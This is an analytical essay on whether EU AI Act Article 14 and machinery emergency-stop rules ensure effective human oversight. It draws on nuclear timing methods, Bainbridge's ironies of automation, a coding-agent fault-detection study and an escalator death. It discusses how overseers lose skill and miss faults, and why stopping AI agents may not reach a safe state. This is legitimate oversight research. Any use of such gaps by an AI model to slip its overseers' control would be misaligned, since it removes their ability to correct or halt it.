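# Legal requirements for human oversight and stop buttons, tested against the record of people taking over from automation

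## What oversight laws ask of people, and what a takeover involves

Human oversight of automation means that a machine runs a process while a person watches, ready to correct it, take control or switch it off. Regulators rely on it in aviation, nuclear power, factory machinery, automated driving and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The best-known recent rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

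A stop button is easy to fit and inspect, but it prevents harm only if someone notices the trouble, understands it and has time to act, and if the process ends in a harmless state once the machine gives up control. An inspector cannot see any of this by looking at the button. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, Green concluded that people largely cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems while giving a false sense of security. Older industries have decades of experience with the same difficulty, and some have measured it.

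### The steps of a takeover and the time they need

A takeover happens when a person assumes control of a process that automation was running, whether the automation asked for help, failed or was switched off. Nuclear regulators have analysed this more carefully than most, because they need to estimate how often takeovers go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method from 2022, divides a human action into detecting a cue, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it, plus coordination between teams when several are involved. The Commission's earlier guide to manual actions during fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), also counts fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked. The person must also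 wait for the action to take effect.

To notice a fault, a person needs a sign they can use. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself, and planted faults in some of its work. Some faults made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem, and participants readily identified those. Other faults were silent, meaning that they passed the checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults, even though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and participants decided for themselves when to move on. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure made participants more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came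 directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

Diagnosis is often the longest step. An alarm shows that a reading is out of range, but the operator still has to work out whether the pump or the sensor has failed. Even after a correct diagnosis, the operator can delay the decision because stopping a process costs money and may create a new hazard.

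Two quantities settle whether all this happens soon enough. The **time available** runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment after which no action can prevent the harm. The **time required** is what the person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. Because the wait for the effect already sits in the time required, the deadline is the moment when the effect must be in place, which may come well after the last useful moment to press a button. A takeover can succeed only if

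time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + take effect < time available.

Suppose an automated system at a waterworks starts adding too much chlorine, and an alarm sounds at once. The water takes 12 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the outlet valve, which leads to the customers. The operator on shift needs 1 minute to pick out the alarm, 5 to establish that the pump is at fault, 1 to decide to close the outlet and 2 to reach the control. The valve then takes 2 minutes to close. The total is 11 minutes, so the bad water stays inside the works. If the alarm had sounded two minutes later, the same response would have been too late. Moving the control to the operator's desk would save most of the two minutes of walking, but the operator would still need seven minutes to pick out the alarm, find the fault and decide what to do.

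Single figures also flatter the result, because crews differ. Most finish near a middle value, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while a few need much longer. The 2022 method therefore treats both times as probability distributions and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

P_t = P(T_required > T_available).

For the time required, the method's developers recommend a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow crews. Give the waterworks operators a median of 11 minutes and let one in six need more than 14. A lognormal curve through those two points puts about 36 percent of them past the 12-minute deadline, although the typical operator meets it. To bring that down to 1 percent, the alarm would have to come nearly 20 minutes ahead. And P_t covers lateness only. A second probability, P_c, covers people who have enough time and still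 get it wrong, and the overall chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

If 5 percent of the operators would misread the fault or close the wrong valve, the total rises to about 40 percent.

The 2007 fire guide describes this as the difference between feasible and reliable actions. An action is *feasible* if people can perform it within the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is *reliable* only if different crews can repeat it dependably under somewhat varying conditions. A law that requires a person to be "able" to stop a system could mean either. The waterworks passes the first test but fails the second badly.

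### Why automation makes takeovers harder

Practice shortens diagnosis and makes the right action more likely, but automation takes that practice away. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic statement of this problem. It deals with process plants and includes examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. They automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks that nobody could think how to automate, so the person has to take over in just those situations the designers could not solve.

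That person has meanwhile lost skill. Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling. People also retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. **Deskilling** is this loss of manual or diagnostic skill in people who seldom use it because automation does the work. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

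Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this and decides on minimal information.

Watching the system does not fill the gap either. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms must therefore do the monitoring, which leaves open who notices when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The first usable sign then comes late, which reduces the time available in the inequality before anyone knows they need to act.

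People who do look can show a related weakness called **automation bias**, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it, or to assume all is well when the system raises no warning. The coding experiment shows something close to the second form, though many participants did run their own checks, which were often too general to expose the fault.

Bainbridge thought people could still be useful as a backup. She wrote that they can be impressive problem solvers when there is no time pressure, and that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice. Her remedies depended on the speed of the process. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not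 build the plant. For slower failures she proposed regular hands-on control or simulator training, though she conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Because operators get little practice when failures are rare, the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training.

Her paper reports no experiment, and some of its claims rest on thin evidence, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment that used case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, restate the argument for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without direct human involvement. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": users approve request after request until they stop reading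 them, and long use weakens the judgement they need to approve requests.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but the evidence that AI agents cause lasting skill loss is still new, and some of it comes from users' own accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agentic tools and success at fixing silent faults. Programming skill did matter, with beginners fixing about 17 percent of the faults and advanced programmers about 57 percent. The study had only 36 participants, who rated their own skill, so it can't settle whether long use erodes ability, but it does suggest that familiarity with the tool doesn't replace knowing the work.

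### Who is responsible, and where a stop leaves the system

The AI Act divides duties between companies. Under Article 3, a **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A **deployer** uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act uses "operator" to cover both of them, along with importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, whereas in a refinery or a power station the word means the person at the controls.

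That person is the **overseer**, who is assigned to watch the system and intervene if needed, such as the pilot in a cockpit or the driver in a car. At the waterworks, the firm that sells the dosing controller is the provider, the water company is the deployer, and the worker on shift is the overseer. The provider designs the alarm and the deployer decides how many people sit in the control room at night, so both affect how much time the overseer will need.

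Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate", a person who must approve before a process can produce anything, from a "switch", a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise continue. They count only the switch as an overseer, and only if that person is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement is part of the process and not an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise hold that to intervene, people need enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

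A **stop function** is any control, from a button to a long shutdown procedure, by which a person ends or suspends automated operation. Using it does not always leave the system in a **safe state**, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Stopping the dosing pump at the waterworks ends the overdose, but the overdosed water is already flowing towards the outlet, and the water behind it now has no disinfectant. Closing the outlet protects customers until the town's storage tanks run dry. In many processes, people must reach a safe state in steps and then maintain it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire guide, for example, refers to "achieving and maintaining" hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has ended but the fuel still gives off heat that must be removed. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as the example of a process that a crew must stabilise because they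 cannot simply shut it down.

### Three questions for every rule and every case

Any rule that relies on a takeover makes assumptions on three points, whether or not its drafters wrote them down.

- **Competence.** What skill, knowledge and current picture of the process does the rule assume in the person who takes over?
- **Time.** How long does the rule assume the person will have, and how long will the person need?
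- **State left behind.** What condition is the system in when the person receives it or stops it, and who keeps it safe afterwards? When the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, for instance, the pilots received an aircraft in flight.

Accident reports, experiments and statutes deal with the same quantities, so an assumption in a statute can be compared with a measured value. Investigators use recorders and interviews to reconstruct when the first sign of trouble appeared, what the crew did and what condition the process was in. Experimenters choose the sign and measure how many people respond, and how fast. Legislators and standards bodies sometimes set the values in advance, for example as a number of seconds, but more often leave them open.

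Accident reports and experiments are both biased as evidence. Investigators write more about takeovers that failed than about the many that went well, so accident files cannot show how often people succeed. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warning signs seem more obvious than they were to the crew. Experiments, in one respect, make people look better at taking over than they would be at work, because laboratory volunteers usually expect something to happen, while an overseer at a plant in its tenth uneventful year does not.

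## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or keeps a water supply safe. Its five paragraphs place duties mainly on providers. Article 13 adds rules for the manual that comes with a system, and Article 26 sets duties for deployers. Companies do not have to comply with these high-risk rules yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late.

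### What the provider and the deployer owe

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. How much this requires depends largely on the word "effectively". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical paper on penalties and oversight, takes the Article to require a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. The Commission reasoned the same way about a neighbouring provision in draft guidelines that were open for comment until June 2026. According to the draft, putting a person in the chain does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output in practice.

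Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. This applies "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 allows measures that the provider builds into the system, "when technically feasible", and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Either kind alone can satisfy the paragraph. In the waterworks example, the maker of the chlorine controller could put a switch for the outlet valve on the operator's desk, or write in the manual that someone must always stay near the valve.

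Paragraph 4 contains the stop button. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
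- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

All five describe what the product must make possible. Nothing in the paragraph obliges anyone to check that a particular overseer can do them.

Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. No other requirement in the Article includes a number. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

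Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* goes somewhat further than Article 14. It calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, and for mechanisms that inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". Without that information, an overseer would have the stop button described in clause (e) but lack the means to use it well.

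The provider must also put the oversight measures in writing. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe them, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to assess them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) considers these requirements weak because both provisions take effect before deployment and the only technical measures they name are those that help people interpret outputs. Neither expressly requires the provider to state how long a stop takes to work or what condition it leaves behind.

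Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

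Private parties therefore control both ways of stopping a running system, as Perez points out. The overseer can press the stop button and the deployer has a duty to suspend the system, but no public authority may do either. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. They set the deadline, which may not exceed fifteen working days. That is reasonable for a faulty product line, but in the waterworks example the overdosed water reaches the outlet in 12 minutes, so only the people on site can stop it.

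### Competence, time and the state left behind

The Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, a standard that is sensible in one respect, since the overseer of a hiring tool needs different knowledge from the overseer of a pumping station. But no provision requires an examination, a minimum amount of practice or a refresher course, or explains how a deployer would know that an overseer falls short. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight and finds two of them in Article 26(2): access to the relevant knowledge, and the power to change what happens. An operator could meet both conditions when appointed and then lose much of the knowledge over years of uneventful monitoring.

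In an opinion quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the European Parliament warned that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". Bainbridge described much the same deskilling in 1983. The final Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the loss of skill, and Recital 73 mentions neither.

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", but the article does not specify how quickly they must be able to intervene. Recital 73 mentions delay only as something oversight might cause, saying that the double check on biometric matches should not bring "unnecessary burden or delays". Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider and the authority "without undue delay", but this applies to notices between organisations, not to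 an overseer's reaction.

So neither company has an express duty to compare the time required with the time available. At the waterworks, the provider could supply a working stop function and clear instructions, and the deployer could appoint a trained operator with full authority. If the alarm sounded two minutes too late, each could still cite a duty it had met. An authority could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, which would be the better reading of paragraph 1, but the authority would have to work out the times itself.

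The Act does not define "safe state" either. In clause (e), the phrase describes how "the system", meaning the AI system, comes to a halt. On a literal reading, a dosing controller that has shut down cleanly is in a safe state even while overdosed water flows towards the town. A broader reading would include the process that the system was controlling. This fits better with paragraph 2, which aims to protect people's health and safety, because a clean shutdown of the software is not enough to do that. Even on the broader reading, the Article does not specify who must keep the process safe after the halt, or for how long.

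The same gap exists in systems that move nothing physical. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into questions for companies that use language models in hiring. One question, under clause (e), is what happens to the cases a system has already processed when a malfunction halts it. Stopping the software does not reinstate an applicant it has already wrongly rejected. The problem is harder with AI agents, because an agent's instructions may still be running on other companies' machines after someone has stopped the model. Perez argues that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where the stop took effect in the chain from the model to those machines. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also objects that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice.

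Recital 75 suggests "fail-safe plans", mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves its intended limits. These are closer than a stop button to an engineer's idea of a safe stop and, for failures too fast for people, to what Bainbridge recommended. However, they belong to the Act's rules on robustness and can work without an overseer.

### How much the qualifiers give away

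Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which can raise the standard as well as lower it. A system that controls a city's water supply on its own needs stronger measures than one that sorts letters, and a provider that treated them alike would breach the paragraph.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 is more of a problem, because it applies to all five abilities, including the stop. Some flexibility is justified, since an abrupt halt can be the most dangerous thing to do to a power grid, and a provider should be free to offer a slow transfer to manual control instead. Clause (e) leaves room for that, because its wording is intervene "or" interrupt. But a provider could also use the phrase in paragraph 4 to argue that a better alarm or a second control station costs too much. For infrastructure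 systems, the provider makes this judgement first and usually alone, because the Act lets it carry out its own **conformity assessment**, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

The proportionality qualifier appears in paragraph 4 but not in paragraph 1, so a system that nobody can effectively oversee should fail to comply, however proportionate its individual measures are. Laux and Ruschemeier read the Article this way and treat effectiveness as the legal standard. A provider would answer that paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" paragraph 1, and that effective oversight therefore means proportionate measures. No court has been able to rule on this because the Article does not apply yet.

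### Which systems the Article covers, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III, or because of the product it belongs to. Point 2 of the annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. "Road traffic" here means running the traffic network, such as its signals, not driving a car. Oil refining is not listed, so an AI system in a refinery would have to come under the Act by another route, such as the rules for the equipment it is built into.

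Article 6(3) exempts systems listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, and the provider decides whether the exemption applies. One ground for exemption is that the system only supports an assessment that a person makes. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may be a significant problem in such cases, because people may rely too heavily on a system meant only to support them. Article 14's warning about automation bias does not apply to exempt systems.

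Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. Article 14 applies in full to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including civil aviation, motor vehicles, railways and ships' equipment. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly all of the Act, including Article 14. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind aircraft or car manufacturers, and it does not directly apply to most of the sectors with the longest record of people taking over from automation. However, lawmakers amended the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components, so Article 14 may influence future rules for cockpits or cars.

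Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and scope but not the wording of Article 14. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system that reaches the market before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that buys a dosing controller in 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for its whole working life without Article 14 applying.

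The Regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Factory machines have their own emergency-stop rules, which are older and far more specific than clause (e), so losing that clause may matter little for ordinary machines.

The amended definition of "safety component" is also narrower. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient do not count. However, as Orrick also notes, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The chlorine controller qualifies for that reason, however its maker describes it. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity would probably not qualify, unless a bad schedule could leave a hospital or a fire crew without water.

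### How a company would show compliance

Most providers will want to rely on a **harmonised standard**, a technical document that European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which according to the Commission means that the authorities must prove that the product does not comply with the law. This applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

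The standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October.

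The draft standard's table of contents suggests that the drafters have noticed the gaps in Article 14. It lists clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", "Testing for automation bias" and "Safe state transition". These are short, mostly well under a page each. DIN notes that the draft is not specific to any sector, so it can hardly set a reaction time in seconds or describe the safe state of a water plant. It will probably give providers a method and leave them to supply the values. That would still be useful, because inspectors could test the reaction time a provider had to write down. The only heading about competency requirements concerns the people who review biometric matches. For other overseers, the contents list shows only training material.

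Until a standard arrives, companies can use non-binding guidance such as that from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). Under its guide, every system must have a mechanism for "immediate deactivation", whatever its level of autonomy, and a business continuity plan to restore the process the system was supporting. The guide does not explain what a safe state is, and immediate deactivation is not the same thing. One of its two running examples is a smart insulin pump. Some patients depend on a steady supply of insulin, so switching off the pump to prevent a wrong dose could leave them without insulin. A continuity plan could deal with this, but only if someone can carry it out before the patient falls ill.

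For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action, because harm to fundamental rights is difficult to reverse. Baum and Laux, however, hold that approving every case is not in itself oversight. They argue that a well-designed arrangement in which the overseer watches the whole process and can step in may protect people better.

The guide's best idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that produces deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether overseers notice. For example, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to spot and correct. This would measure overseers' competence, which the Act itself does not do. AESIA reasonably confines the mode to test environments, because a false dose in real use could hurt someone. As with other experiments, the results would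 therefore probably overstate how well overseers perform in real use, such as on an ordinary night shift.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist turns the Article into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has a stop button to intervene with. Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can certify oversight that does not work. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This requires expertise in psychology and user studies, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and somebody has to decide whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

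The two methods would give different results for the waterworks. It would pass the checklist, since it has an alarm, a trained operator and a valve that closes, but a test with a few dozen operators would show that over a third of them finish too late. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers are unclear. That rule seems too lenient for infrastructure, because the checklist answers for the waterworks would be clear and no experiment would follow. The size of the possible harm, and how little time there is to prevent it, would be better reasons to require a test.

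They also warn that without a testable standard, small companies cannot tell whether they comply, and that almost any arrangement can pass as compliant because a company can later describe whatever it did as the best option available.

### Critics of the Article, and its defence

Laux and Ruschemeier concentrate on automation bias, the only psychological bias that the Act names. Clause (b) requires the provider to make overseers aware of it. Research links the bias to the system's design, but also to tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer largely controls. A provider may also be tempted to meet the duty by only adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effective oversight requires measures that make the bias less likely, and that deployers share this duty through Article 26(2).

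Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could easily enforce Article 14's provision on awareness of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Suppose a provider calls a hiring tool fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is only 75 percent, but an overseer who looks into the case may still reasonably find the selection fair. This problem is smaller in a water plant, where a laboratory can measure the chlorine. Laux and Ruschemeier also propose using the time stamps on overseers' decisions as evidence. Experts could check them for lapses of attention, and the same records would help to show how long a takeover takes.

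Ben Green's more fundamental criticism is that oversight policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The Act offers some protection against this, because a provider must meet the other high-risk requirements whether or not a person oversees the system. Paragraph 3 weakens that protection by letting the provider address a risk with an instruction to the deployer. Green would require an institution that wants to use an algorithm to show in advance that its form of oversight works.

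Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports on a 2026 commentary by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden. Fink groups the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment, and cautions against assuming that a person's presence alone makes decisions safer or fairer. Civil servants may be formally responsible for a decision without the understanding or time to influence it, which Fink calls setting the human up for failure.

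But Fink also thinks that people can do more than catch errors. They are poor at checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can listen to the person a decision affects and answer for the result. On this view, oversight serves accountability as well as safety, so Article 14 may still be worth having even though experiments show it is weak at preventing errors. This is a good defence of oversight in tax offices and border posts, where an official can reopen a case the following week. It is much weaker for a process that can injure people within minutes, because a responsible person without enough time to act would be blamed for injuries they could not prevent.

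The Article's breadth can also be defended, because one text has to cover everything from power supply to pay. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of a system that decides salary increases, where the overseer might ignore individual decisions and only check that the overall pattern stays within a set level of parity. A reaction time in seconds would make no sense for such a system. Still, the Act could have required each provider to work out and publish the time available and the time required for its own system, without setting either figure itself. The nuclear method described earlier works like this, with one procedure but different numbers for each plant and action.

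Defenders can also argue from paragraph 2 that oversight need not be perfect, because it only has to deal with the risk that remains after the other safeguards. This is true of the average risk. But the remaining cases are the ones Bainbridge worried about, which the designers could not solve, and the overseer gets less practice as the other safeguards improve.

Some critics therefore want proof that oversight works before a system goes into use. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article recommended that the conformity assessment include randomised controlled trials of oversight, which assign people to different arrangements at random. It also said that a system should not be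 used in its existing form if overseers could not correct its biases. Lawmakers did not adopt the idea. Trials for every high-risk system would be expensive, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect little appetite for them among legislators and standards bodies. The cost is easier to justify for the much smaller group of systems in Annex III point 2, and plants that already train their operators on simulators could run the trials there.

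## Emergency-stop rules for machines, and three stops that failed

The "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act resembles the red emergency-stop button on factory machines, which was subject to detailed rules long before the Act. The main ones are ISO 13850, an international standard on emergency stops; IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines; and the European Union's law on machinery.

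### What a machine's stop button must do

Under ISO 13850, as Perez notes, a "single human action" sets off an emergency stop, and the stop overrides all the machine's other functions. The operator doesn't have to enter a code or switch out of automatic mode first. The standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection, so putting a button next to a blade doesn't excuse a manufacturer from covering it.

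IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Braking a machine with its motor can stop it faster than cutting the power at once. Suppose a heavy saw blade takes 60 seconds to coast to rest, but its motor can brake it in 6. A category 0 stop would leave the teeth moving 54 seconds longer than a category 1 stop. But if the fault is in the motor's controls, the braking may fail, and cutting the power is the better choice. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops and leaves the choice between them to the designer's risk assessment. Category 2 suits a robot that pauses while a worker loads a part, but it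 is unsuitable for emergencies because a fault could set the robot moving again.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes similar ideas binding. Emergency-stop controls must be clearly visible and quick to reach. The device must stop "the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements, such as rollers opening to free a trapped hand. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The Regulation describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

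The words "hazardous process" mean that the stop must end the danger, not just halt the software. Article 14 leaves this point open. Another provision requires the stop controls of machines designed to work together to be able to stop related equipment as well, if its continued operation may be dangerous. If the chlorine pump and the outlet valve at the waterworks counted as machines of this kind, a button that stopped only the pump would probably not comply, because the overdosed water would keep flowing towards the town.

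Several other provisions deal with the hazards of stopping. A power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and a machine must not drop what it is holding. For example, cutting power to a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet releases the load. If a machine must start or stop in a particular order to be safe, it must have devices that enforce that order.

The Regulation allows some machines to have no emergency stop. The exception covers hand-held and hand-guided machines, and those where the device "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk requires. To use the second ground, a manufacturer has to show that the device would not lessen the risk, and cannot argue that it would cost too much. The AI Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" could allow similar exceptions,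 but it gives no test for them.

The rules are less precise about people. Designers must place controls so that operators can use them "without hesitation or loss of time", and must try to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns. The nearest equivalent to Article 14's overseer is the supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle in a quarry. Where relevant, this supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when a situation requires intervention. From a distance, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. These requirements are much firmer than Article 14's, but they specify no reaction time and require no test of the supervisor.

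The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then a directive from 2006 remains in force, with a very similar emergency-stop clause.

Machines that contain AI will get further rules, although Article 14 no longer applies to them directly since the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The law firm Cooley explains that the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, these acts must carry over the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, along with rules on matters such as quality management and incident reporting. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the Commission must adopt them in time to apply from 2 August 2028. Some machines may therefore be subject to two stop clauses.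 A manufacturer that fully meets the older clause would probably have little left to do under clause (e), but meeting clause (e) would not satisfy the older clause.

Even a well-designed emergency stop helps only if someone uses it at the right moment and stopping makes things safer. The three cases below test those assumptions, although the Machinery Regulation governs none of them, because one happened on an American escalator and the regulation excludes aircraft and trains.

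### Davis station: a button nobody pressed

Stopping an escalator takes no training. The danger is usually visible, anyone may press the button, and people can still use the escalator as stairs once it stops.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

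The first passer-by could have pressed the button within seconds, so the failure belongs under P_c, the chance that people with enough time still get it wrong. Two of the riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on. They had evidently seen that he needed help, but they did not connect his trouble with the button. Others, on the staircase alongside, may have thought he was drunk or asleep. General indifference is a poor explanation, since Perez cites research on video footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine of ten public conflicts. However, a fight is easier to recognise than a man slowly choking on his shirt.

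After the death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs the station, started a campaign to remind people about the buttons. Its statement, quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, stressed that anyone can stop an escalator by pressing the red button labelled "STOP" at the top or bottom. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator.

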